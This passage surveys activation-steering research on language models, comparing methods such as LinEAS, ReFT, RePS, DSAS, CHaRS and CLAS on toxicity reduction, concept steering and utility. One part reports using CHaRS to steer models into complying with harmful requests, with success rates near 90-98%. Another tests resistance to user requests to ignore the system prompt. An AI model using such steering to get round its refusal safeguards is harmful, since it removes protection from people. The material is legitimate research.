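Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, come closest to covering the whole table with one type of map. They start from a prompt that successfully steers the model, such as an instruction to be sycophantic. The model writes a response to this prompt, and they run the same response through the model again without the instruction. Each response token then has two activations, one with the instruction and one without, so every source activation has an exact target. Their maps add a steering vector whose strength depends on the token, because they found that a prompt changes some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all.

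They train either a single map or maps at all layers together, and the loss is either the squared distance to the target activations or the next-token loss. With a single map, the activation loss still includes all later layers, which is the look-ahead described above. Changing only the loss gives a clean comparison of the two columns. The comparison between one map and many is less clean because the number of steered layers also changes. Heyman and Vandeputte report that the next-token loss can work better for behaviours that their simple maps approximate badly, since it doesn't force the intermediate activations to follow those produced by the prompt.

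### What each loss needs

The text loss trains the maps on what users will read. It also provides a training signal at every token of every response, while LinEAS reduces each text to one average per layer. But someone has to supply good responses, and training treats every word in them as correct, including incidental details of topic and style.

In the toxicity task, for example, the 32 non-toxic Jigsaw sentences are examples of acceptable text, but they are also short, informal online comments. Next-token training on them teaches a model to write such comments in general, which may be one reason why ReFT damaged utility. A distributional loss also uses the toxic comments. Both sets share features such as informality, so changing those features would not reduce the loss.

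Matching activations is only a proxy for changing behaviour. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested the link in two settings, one with a Qwen model and one with a Llama model. Replacing the activation at one layer with the one the model naturally has when it does the target task gave less than 2% of the gain they got by replacing the activations at all the remaining layers too. Mean-difference steering achieved 54% and 82% of the reference effect in the two settings, but only with vectors 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural change.

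So in these settings, matching the target at one layer was neither sufficient nor necessary for successful steering. This is less of a problem for LinEAS than for single-layer methods, because LinEAS matches activations at many layers, and steering worked when Shih and colleagues replaced activations at many layers. However, they replaced whole activation vectors, whereas LinEAS only matches the distribution of each coordinate.

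### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing methods from both columns with prompting. It has 500 concepts for each of four layers, two each in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The concepts are short descriptions of features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

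Each concept has 144 training examples. In half of them, GPT-4o-mini answers an instruction and works the concept into its response. In the other half, the Gemma model answers different instructions normally. In the test, the steered model answers ten new instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. The responses to five of the instructions determine which strength to use, and the responses to the other five determine the score.

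A language model gives each response three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 1.2. A single 0 makes the overall score 0, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept and ignoring the instruction.

| Method | Fitted to | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
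|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | – | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | Text | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| LoRA | Text | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | Text and labels | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | Activations | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Plain steering vector | Text | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

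ReFT-r1 is a rank-one method that jointly learns to detect a concept and to add it. Its steering score was about twice that of the mean difference or higher, and LoReFT scored higher still. Prompting matched LoReFT on the small model and did much better than it on the larger one. The mean difference was among the best methods for detecting a concept, so a direction that separates two sets of text well may still steer poorly.

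The data may also have put the mean difference at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so the mean difference includes differences between the two models' styles. AxBench did not test Linear-AcT or LinEAS, and its results for mean differences may not apply to them.

Later work traced much of the text-trained vector's failure in the last row of the table to the steering strength used during training. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained the same kind of vector with the same loss but picked a random strength at each training step. The score at layer 10 of the 2B model rose from 0.072 to 0.663. A poor score on AxBench may therefore reflect how researchers trained a method more than which loss they used.

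### Training on preferences

The same study introduced reference-free preference steering, or RePS. The next-token loss only raises the probability of the response with the concept. RePS also lowers the probability of an ordinary response to the same instruction. If y₊ is the response with the concept and y₋ the ordinary one, the first part of the loss is −log σ(Δ), where σ is the logistic function and

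Δ = (β/|y₊|) log p(y₊ | x) − (1/|y₋|) log p(y₋ | x)

Here p is the steered model's probability, and dividing by the number of tokens, |y|, keeps response length from deciding the comparison. The weight β is at least 1 and grows when the unsteered model assigns a low probability to the response with the concept. The second part of the loss removes any positive component of the activation along the steering vector and then trains the model to prefer the ordinary response instead, so the same vector can both add and suppress a concept.

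BiPO, an earlier preference method, compares the steered model's probabilities with the original model's. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this limits steering, because steering requires responses the original model would hardly ever give, such as an answer about programming that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. BiPO vectors scored only about 0.2 on the Gemma-2 models.

| Method and loss | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
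|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Vector, next-token | 0.663 | 0.568 | 0.788 | 0.580 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Vector, RePS | 0.756 | 0.606 | 0.892 | 0.624 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoReFT, next-token | 0.768 | 0.790 | 0.722 | 0.725 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| LoReFT, RePS | 0.758 | 0.805 | 0.757 | 0.759 | 0.651 | 0.436 |

RePS improved the vectors on every model, though only slightly on the largest two. It beat prompting in three of the four tests on the 2B model and in none on the larger models. LoReFT, which had maps at four layers, did better than a single vector on the smallest model but almost failed on the largest. Wu, Yu and colleagues think a longer search for good settings might help. LoReFT also differs from the single vector in its form and in the tokens it edits, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training.

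The vectors had a clearer advantage when users tried to override an instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested 20 rules that required the model to leave something out, and added requests to ignore the system prompt. On Gemma-3-27B, the RePS vector scored 0.734 for suppression, compared with 0.275 for an instruction at the start of the prompt. Prompting suppressed better on the ordinary AxBench concepts, where there was no such attack.

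### The latest scores and their cost

Two replies in 2026 improved on the original scores. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) used supervision to choose and label sparse autoencoder features, and came close to the benchmark's LoRA score. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) edits only part of the prompt, as ReFT does. It adds a steering vector to four tokens, usually the first two and last two, and trains the vector's strength along with its direction. With a preference loss, this method scored 0.803 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.698 for prompting.

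Bao and colleagues also tested the steered models on short versions of MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Both vectors below were trained with the preference loss.

| Model | Method | AxBench score | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | No steering | – | 74.0% | 93.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | 1.075 | 62.1% | 88.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Vector on all tokens | 0.886 | 41.3% | 4.2% |
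| Gemma-2-9B | Vector on prompt tokens | 0.905 | 56.2% | 66.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | No steering | – | 74.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Prompting | 1.060 | 63.8% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Vector on all tokens | 0.982 | 39.2% | 6.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Vector on prompt tokens | 1.102 | 59.2% | 79.2% |

On the 32B model, the prompt-only vector scored slightly higher than prompting, but it lowered the arithmetic score by 18 points, while prompting lowered it by 4. The vector applied to all tokens had a respectable AxBench score but almost destroyed the model's ability to do arithmetic. AxBench's relevance and fluency ratings do not reflect this kind of damage. Some loss is unavoidable when a model has to bring an unrelated concept into a calculation, but prompting for the same concepts did far less harm.

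Heyman and Vandeputte also report that their maps compare favourably with prompting on AxBench. A map trained to imitate a successful prompt can do better than the prompt because the researchers can filter out of the training data the responses in which the prompt failed.

### Steering maps as weight changes

A coordinate-wise map after a linear layer can be folded into that layer's weights, and several studies from 2026 extend this link between steering and fine-tuning. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write both as changes to a linear layer Wh + b:

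(W + mΔW)h + (b + mΔb)

where m is the strength. Fine-tuning the layer changes W and b freely. LoRA changes only W, by a product of two small matrices. A steering vector changes only b. In this notation, a coordinate-wise map multiplies each row of W by its own factor and also changes b. LoReFT doesn't fit so neatly, because it acts on the residual stream, which has no weight matrix of its own, and only on some tokens.

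Xu and colleagues measured how the strength of each kind of change affects preference and utility. Preference is how much more likely the model is to give a response with the target property than a matching response without it. Utility is the probability that the model gives either of the two responses. For all three kinds of change, preference rose roughly in a straight line, then levelled off, while utility was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. They attribute the fall in utility to the distance between the steered activations and those the model normally produces.

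Their experiments also compare the two losses fairly directly, using steering vectors at the same layer. On ten AxBench concepts with Gemma-2-9B, the mean-difference vector scored 1.06 and a vector trained on text scored 1.45. On Qwen2.5-7B, the scores were 1.00 and 1.58. The kind of change made to the model mattered less than the loss. With the same text loss on Gemma-2-9B, fine-tuning the layer scored 1.45 and LoRA scored 1.52. Training on text clearly beat matching the means at a single layer, but matching means is the simplest activation loss, and the test doesn't show how a richer one would do.

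*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) similarly reports that a trained shift comes within 6% of a LoRA adapter's score on AxBench with Gemma-2-2B. The shift lost the most on relevance to the instruction.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, use the link to ask where a map should go. For small changes, editing an MLP's input has much the same effect as changing its first weight matrices, but it cannot reproduce a change to the last matrix, which acts after the nonlinear function. Editing the MLP's output can reproduce that change, but it misses what attention and the residual stream contribute. Adila and colleagues therefore put their maps after the whole block. With only 0.04% as many trained parameters as the full model, these maps came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average. By this reasoning, steering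 at the normalisation layer before the MLP, as LinEAS does in the Qwen and DeepSeek models, limits what a map can do.

The same analysis shows that a map after the block can't always change the incoming stream without changing the MLP's output, or vice versa, because it receives their sum. Weight changes can adjust the MLP's output separately. Training the map and the weight changes together improved on training either one alone by up to 3.8%.

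### From LoRA adapters to steering vectors

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, do the reverse and turn trained weight changes into steering vectors. They multiply a LoRA adapter by a strength s and compute how fast a layer's activation changes as s increases from zero. The steering vector is this rate averaged over many prompts. For example, if a layer has one weight w and the adapter changes it by Δw, the layer computes (w + sΔw)x. The rate is then Δw · x, and the steering vector is Δw times the average x. The vector approximates the adapter's effect well when the inputs are similar and the activation changes almost linearly with s.

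They trained adapters for three habits (using elaborate analogies, bullet points or archaic language) on three models, then steered at one layer towards every combination of the habits. A classifier judged whether each output matched the request. The best version of their method succeeded 46.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.3% for Linear-AcT and 27.4% for CAA. Most of the lead came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, where the method succeeded 64.7% of the time and Linear-AcT 25.4%. On Gemma-4-E2B, the two were nearly equal, at 32.0% and 31.3%. The adapters themselves, applied to the weights at all layers, reached 79.9% on average, so the single-layer vectors lost much of the adapters' effect.

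Steering at every layer might be expected to recover it, but the result depended on the model:

| Model | One layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.5% | 35.4% |

On Mistral-7B, success with analogies fell from 16.6% to 0.3%. A possible reason is that Kunda and colleagues train the adapters of all layers together but compute each steering vector as a separate approximation around the unmodified model. No later step corrects the combined error. This would be the same weakness as in independent fitting. Retraining the vectors jointly on the text loss, starting from these values, would show whether joint training can fix it.

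## DSAS and CHaRS: maps that depend on the input

Linear-AcT and LinEAS fit their maps to source texts but apply them to every text. In the example with source values 0, 1 and 2, the map 2a + 1 also moves target values, which need no change. This matters because most of what a model writes isn't toxic even without steering.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* gives an extreme case. The researchers fitted maps from 32 sentences about bananas to 32 refusals, then had the model continue "Once upon a time". Without steering, it wrote about an old man in a forest. With CAA it wrote about a class in a computer program, and with LinEAS it began quoting an ancient Chinese text. Neither steered continuation had anything to do with bananas or refusals.

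### A gate for each activation

Dynamically scaled activation steering, or DSAS, keeps an existing map T and adds a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the map to apply to each token. At each layer, the gate for an activation z is

h(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ·z + c)))

and the steered activation is

z + λ h(z) (T(z) − z)

where θ is a vector, c is a number and λ is the overall strength. If T adds 2 to some coordinate and λ is 1, a token with a gate of 0.9 moves by 1.8 and a token with a gate of 0.1 moves by 0.2.

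Fitting the gate requires a third set of texts, the control texts, which steering should leave alone. The researchers run the source and control texts through the unmodified model and average each text's activations over its tokens. At each layer, they reduce these averages to their five main directions of variation and train a logistic classifier to tell source from control. The gate is the classifier's estimated probability that an activation comes from the source. The gates for Qwen2.5-1.5B have about 43,000 parameters, half as many as the model's LinEAS maps.

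The target texts can also serve as control texts when the target is broad, such as non-toxic text in general, but a narrow target, such as refusals, requires other texts as controls. In the banana experiment, the control texts were sentences of similar structure about cats, books and other subjects. With DSAS, the fairy tale remained a fairy tale even at λ = 2.

DSAS steers many harmless tokens because its gates detect toxicity only roughly. Trained on 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, the gates classified 76% to 80% of 600 new comments correctly. DSAS also applies them to single tokens, although they were trained on sentence averages. The researchers tested this on 2,000 online posts in which people had marked the toxic passages. Within toxic posts, the gates ranked a marked token above an unmarked one 70% to 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

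A useless classifier does little harm, because it gives every token a gate of about 0.5. When the researchers added heavy noise to the training activations, DSAS behaved like the original map at half strength.

### Gates respond to earlier maps

Every gate is fitted on the unmodified model, so this is independent training. During steering, however, a gate's input includes the effect of earlier maps. If those maps have already moved a token's activation close to those of non-toxic text, the gate's value falls and the next map changes the activation less.

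In the earlier example, 30 independently fitted vectors each added the full difference between toxic and non-toxic text. If toxic activations start at 0 and non-toxic ones at 1, the 30 vectors move a toxic activation to 30. Suppose instead that each layer multiplies its vector by the gate 1/(1 + e^(10(a − 0.5))), where a is the current activation. The gate is 0.993 at 0 and 0.007 at 1, so the first layer makes almost the whole correction, and the activation ends at about 1.1. A less steep gate would overshoot more, but gates can still prevent some of the damage from independent fitting without joint training.

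DSAS usually works best with λ above 1, although λ = 1 is supposed to be the full map. One reason is that gates below 1 weaken every edit. For a second reason, the researchers point to clearly toxic and clearly non-toxic tokens in Gemma2-2B, which they picked out using the gates. The means of these two groups were 2.84 times as far apart as the means of the sentence averages, and the researchers conclude that λ should be about 2.84. This is probably an overestimate, because picking tokens by the gate's own output widens the gap between the groups even if toxic and non-toxic tokens hardly differ.

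### Training the gate and the map together

The end-to-end version trains the gates and the LinEAS maps of all layers at once. It drops the five-direction reduction and the source and control labels. The steered activation becomes

z + λ f(θ·z + c) (ω ⊙ z + b − z)

where f is either the logistic function, as before, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

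The LinEAS loss alone can't train a useful gate. It only measures how far the steered source texts are from the target, so nothing rewards a low gate on other texts. The researchers found that the gates then rise to nearly 1 for every token, which gives plain LinEAS again. They therefore add a second term that penalises changes to control texts:

loss = LinEAS loss + γ Σ over ℓ, (1/n) Σ over i, ‖steered average of text i − original average of text i‖²

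This term needs no sorting because each control text has an exact target, its own unsteered activations. It covers all layers, so it also counts the effects of an early edit on later layers. But it compares averages over tokens, so it does not penalize edits that cancel out within a text.

Raising the weight γ from 0.02 to 10 had little effect on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Toxicity rose from 12.3% to 13.3% and MMLU from 59.9% to 60.7%. At γ = 50, the penalty almost eliminated steering, and toxicity was 23.1%. The main experiments use γ = 1.

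### DSAS against plain LinEAS

The toxicity experiments used 32 toxic, 32 non-toxic and 32 control sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, and TET for testing. All maps acted on the attention outputs. The researchers varied λ from 0 to 10. For each method, the table gives the lowest percentage of toxic completions among settings that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered MMLU by at most 3% of its original value.

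| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.50 | 18.53 | 29.39 |
| CAA | 13.67 | 4.51 | 14.19 |
| CAA with DSAS | 8.64 | 3.48 | 9.79 |
| ITI | 16.50 | 6.97 | 18.76 |
| ITI with DSAS | 11.79 | 3.17 | 13.84 |
| LinEAS | 9.78 | 6.50 | 15.57 |
| LinEAS with DSAS | 3.98 | 2.26 | 12.80 |
| LinEAS and gate trained together, ReLU | 5.18 | 1.64 | 12.89 |
| LinEAS and gate trained together, logistic | 6.11 | 0.91 | 14.83 |

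Adding a gate lowered toxicity for every method on every model. Some of the gain on Gemma2-2B may come from stronger steering, because LinEAS with DSAS raised perplexity to 15.48 while plain LinEAS left it at 14.78. Over the whole range of λ, the gated versions also generally had a better trade-off between toxicity and both MMLU and perplexity.

Training the gate jointly helped much less than adding the gate itself. Joint training helped on Gemma2-2B, made no real difference on Qwen2.5-7B with ReLU, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse than fitting the gate afterwards. With the logistic function, joint training on Qwen2.5-7B did not improve on the trade-off of plain LinEAS. The researchers suspect a wider search for settings would help.

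The CAA rows also weaken the case for training the maps jointly. CAA fits every layer independently, yet it beat plain LinEAS on two of the three models, and CAA with DSAS had the best result on Qwen2.5-7B. However, some of the LinEAS maps may have been well short of a full fit. The researchers trained them for 150 steps with Adam, an optimiser that changes each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step. The rate started at 0.0005 and declined, so no scale or shift could move much more than 0.04 in total. An incomplete fit would be another reason for λ above 1.

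Three other methods that adapt to the input did not match the best DSAS combination on any model. One of them, CAST, either steers the whole text or leaves it all unsteered. It lowered toxicity to 11.13% on Qwen2.5-7B, better than every version of LinEAS, but hardly reduced it on Gemma2-2B. The study did not include Linear-AcT.

### When a concept forms several clusters

DSAS varies how far each token's activation moves, but uses the same underlying map for every token. In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue that the direction should vary too, because the activations for one concept can form several clusters. When they grouped the activations of harmful requests in Gemma2-9B-Instruct, the clusters had recognisable themes, such as fraud, malware and misinformation. The clustering method returns as many clusters as the user asks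 for, so these themes are better evidence of distinct groups than the fact that it found clusters.

A map can match the target distribution in every coordinate and still miss the target clusters. For example, half the source activations might lie around (0, 0) and half around (4, 4), with the target clusters around (0, 3) and (4, 1). Both sets have the mean (2, 2), so the mean-difference vector is zero. Linear-AcT leaves the first coordinate unchanged, since its values are 0 and 4 on both sides, and maps the second coordinate from 0 and 4 to 1 and 3. This moves the source clusters to (0, 1) and (4, 3). Each coordinate's distribution now matches the target's, so the LinEAS loss is zero, but no activation is near a target cluster.

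Moving the first cluster up by 3 and the second down by 3 solves the problem. A full matrix could also send both centres to the right places, but it would change the shape of each cluster. Abdullaev and colleagues' method, CHaRS, uses a separate shift for each pair of clusters:

1. Divide the source activations and the target activations into K clusters each, and compute the centres a₁ to a_K and b₁ to b_K.
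2. Match source clusters to target clusters by optimal transport, with the squared distance between centres as the cost. The result is a table of weights Pᵢⱼ, which may split one source cluster between several target clusters.
3. For each activation x, average the shifts bⱼ − aᵢ, giving more weight to source clusters near x.

The map is

T(x) = x + α Σ over i, j, wᵢⱼ(x) (bⱼ − aᵢ)

where α is the strength and wᵢⱼ(x) is proportional to Pᵢⱼ e^(−‖x − aᵢ‖²/(2s²)). The width s controls how quickly a cluster's influence fades with distance. With K = 1, CHaRS reduces to the mean-difference vector.

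In the example, the squared distance from (0, 0) is 9 to (0, 3) and 17 to (4, 1), so the matching is correct. But the blend can still give substantial weight to the other cluster's shift. Abdullaev and colleagues set the width s from the median squared distance to the centres, which is 16 for an activation at (0, 0). If s² = 16, the activation's own cluster gets a weight of 0.73 and the other gets 0.27. The two shifts point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so at α = 1 the activation moves up by only 1.4. That is less than halfway to its target, but it still ends up closer than with Linear-AcT.

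### CHaRS against Linear-AcT

For the toxicity test, Abdullaev and colleagues fitted CHaRS sequentially, like Linear-AcT. They tested both methods on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model | Method | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, language-model judge | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
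| Gemma2-2B | CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| Llama3-8B | Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| Llama3-8B | CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

CHaRS produced less toxic text than Linear-AcT on every model by both measures, most clearly on Llama3-8B. It also had higher perplexity and lower MMLU on all three models, although Abdullaev and colleagues write that it does not reduce general utility relative to Linear-AcT. Its lower toxicity may therefore come partly from stronger steering. Comparing the methods at several strengths, as was done for DSAS, would show how much of the gain comes from the clusters.

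On images, CHaRS balanced the cyberpunk style with the original content better than Linear-AcT did over a range of steering strengths. In a survey of 44 people, 54% preferred CHaRS's images for the cyberpunk style and 79% for the sketch style. More than half also found its images closer to the original caption.

In a third test, they steered instruction-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. Replacing the mean-difference vector with CHaRS raised the success rate from 91% to 98% on Gemma2-9B and from 83% to 89% on Qwen2.5-32B. Each gain is seven of the 104 requests in the test. The success rate varied irregularly as K went from 1 to 15, and for the models they plotted, the main results match those at the best K. Choosing the best of 15 settings on so few requests would produce some gain by chance.

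CHaRS only shifts activations. When Abdullaev and colleagues also gave each pair of clusters its own scale for every coordinate, success on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 95% to 87%. They suggest that the clusters contained too little data to estimate the scales.

### Learning the strength from output text

A DSAS gate learns to recognise source texts, which is a different task from finding the strength that works best. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, train the strength directly. Their method, CLAS, adds a fixed direction d at every layer, multiplied by a strength that depends on the activation h:

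h ← h + (w·h + c) d

The direction is computed from labelled prompts, for example as a difference of means. Training then sets w and c at all layers together by minimising the next-token loss on example responses, as ReFT does.

Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS on 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation and refusing unsafe requests, with ten example responses per task. The table shows average accuracy in percent when every method used the same mean-difference directions.

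| Strength | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 46.8 | 69.0 | 75.9 | 74.6 |
| DSAS gate | 48.1 | 67.7 | 73.8 | 73.7 |
| CLAS | 58.6 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 87.2 |

The DSAS gate did not clearly improve on a constant strength. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to DSAS using one overall strength for all layers, although activation sizes differ between layers, and to its gates learning when to steer rather than how much. The test also included only prompts that needed steering, so it could not show the benefit of leaving other prompts unsteered, which is what DSAS is designed to do.

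Besides depending on context, CLAS differs from constant strength by using a separate strength for each layer and training these strengths jointly on the output text. Comparing CLAS with a version that fixes w at zero would isolate the effect of context, because that version still learns a constant strength for each layer with the same loss.

Training the strengths can do much to make up for a poor direction. On Qwen2.5-7B, random directions reached 32.0% with a constant strength and 72.4% with CLAS. A constant strength with directions from Hsu and colleagues' best probe reached only 65.1%. On the three Llama models, random directions with CLAS stayed below good directions with a constant strength.

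All ten of CLAS's training responses show the desired behaviour, so it has the same weakness as end-to-end DSAS without the control term. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B to refuse toxic requests, its accuracy on MMLU questions fell by 88 points with CLAS, 92 with ReFT and 6 with a constant strength. Since the drop was also large with ReFT, the narrow training data are a likelier cause than the form of the map. Accuracy fell much less on the other models, and two of them improved.

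### Choosing a layer for each input

The layer where a map is applied can also depend on the input. In *Where to Steer*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026) steer at a single layer, which they choose separately for each prompt. They argue that using one layer takes less computation, leaves fewer settings to tune and avoids interactions between maps. Steering at several layers would also require deciding how many to use. Using one layer avoids the problem that joint training addresses, but its effect can be too weak. On DeepSeek-7B, a mean-difference vector at the middle layer did not reduce toxicity.

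They measured how strongly the model's preference for the desired answer to a multiple-choice question changed with the steering strength. Using the best layer for each prompt instead of the best fixed layer increased this effect on both chat models they tested. The average increase was 55% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, and on Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat it was 86%. The best layer for a prompt was on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed one in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen.

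These gains are an upper limit, because they come from trying all 32 or 40 layers on each prompt and keeping the best. In practice, a small network has to predict the layer from an embedding of the prompt. Gadgil and colleagues report that steering at the predicted layer consistently worked better than steering at a fixed layer, including on prompts unlike those in training.

### Gates for two behaviours at once

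Combining two LinEAS maps without gates produced both concepts in only 19% of texts. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026) address this problem with CLAS in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*. CLAS steers towards one of nine languages and one of 14 behaviours at the same time, such as humorous answers in Polish. It adds both directions at every layer, each with its own gate. The scores below combine success at both goals with relevance to the question, averaged over nine models and all 126 pairs of language and behaviour.

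| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Constant strengths | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Second gate trained with the first one active but fixed | 78.3 |
| Both gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Prompting | 72.4 |

"Together" here refers to the two behaviours, since every gated version trains all layers at once. Separate gates gained 15.2 points over constant strengths. Training the second gate with the first one active added 13.5 more, and adjusting both gates added only another 4.2. So most of the gain over separate gates came from letting one gate adapt to the other, which a sequential method can do. However, part of the 13.5 points may come from better examples, because the last two gated versions also learned from responses that show both behaviours, while the separate gates were trained on one behaviour at a time.

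In Llama-3.1-8B, the two gates had the same sign for 71% of tokens and layers when trained separately, but only 39% when trained together. When the signs differed, one gate pushed towards its behaviour while the other pushed away from its own. Gurgurov and colleagues interpret the drop in agreement as coordination. It also suggests that a jointly trained gate might work badly if a user switched the other one off.

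Gates also preserved more of the models' knowledge than constant strengths did. Two Llama models averaged 70.7% on four benchmarks without steering, 63.9% with two jointly trained gates and 41.6% with two constant strengths.

### Are these maps still linear?

CLAS is still an affine map. Multiplying out its formula gives

(I + d wᵀ) h + c d

where I is the identity matrix and d wᵀ is the matrix whose entries are products of the entries of d and w. This is a rank-one ReFT map whose direction comes from a probe instead of from training. With two gates, the matrix has two such terms and the map is still affine. A strength that depends on the input therefore doesn't need a nonlinear map. Even 2a + 1 moves different values by different amounts.

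The comparison with ReFT therefore mostly tests whether fixing the direction in advance helps. Across ten of the tasks on Qwen2.5-7B, CLAS with probe directions averaged 86.3% and rank-one ReFT averaged 76.8%. CLAS also did better on the two larger Llama models, but on Llama-3.2-1B ReFT averaged 65.1% and CLAS 58.3%. CLAS's directions came from up to 200 additional labelled prompts per task, which ReFT did not use.

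An affine strength is zero only where w·h + c = 0, so it cannot leave a whole region of activations unchanged. The logistic gate in DSAS can be close to zero throughout a region, and a ReLU gate can be exactly zero there, but either gate makes the map nonlinear. CHaRS is also nonlinear, although it builds its map from constant shifts. In *Where to Steer*, the edit at the chosen layer can be an ordinary steering vector, but the choice of layer is not a linear function of the prompt.

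Nonlinear gates add a little computation each time the model runs, because a user can't fold the gated map into the model's weights, as they could a plain coordinate-wise map. In timing tests on two Qwen models, adding DSAS to a steering vector slowed text generation by 2% to 6%.
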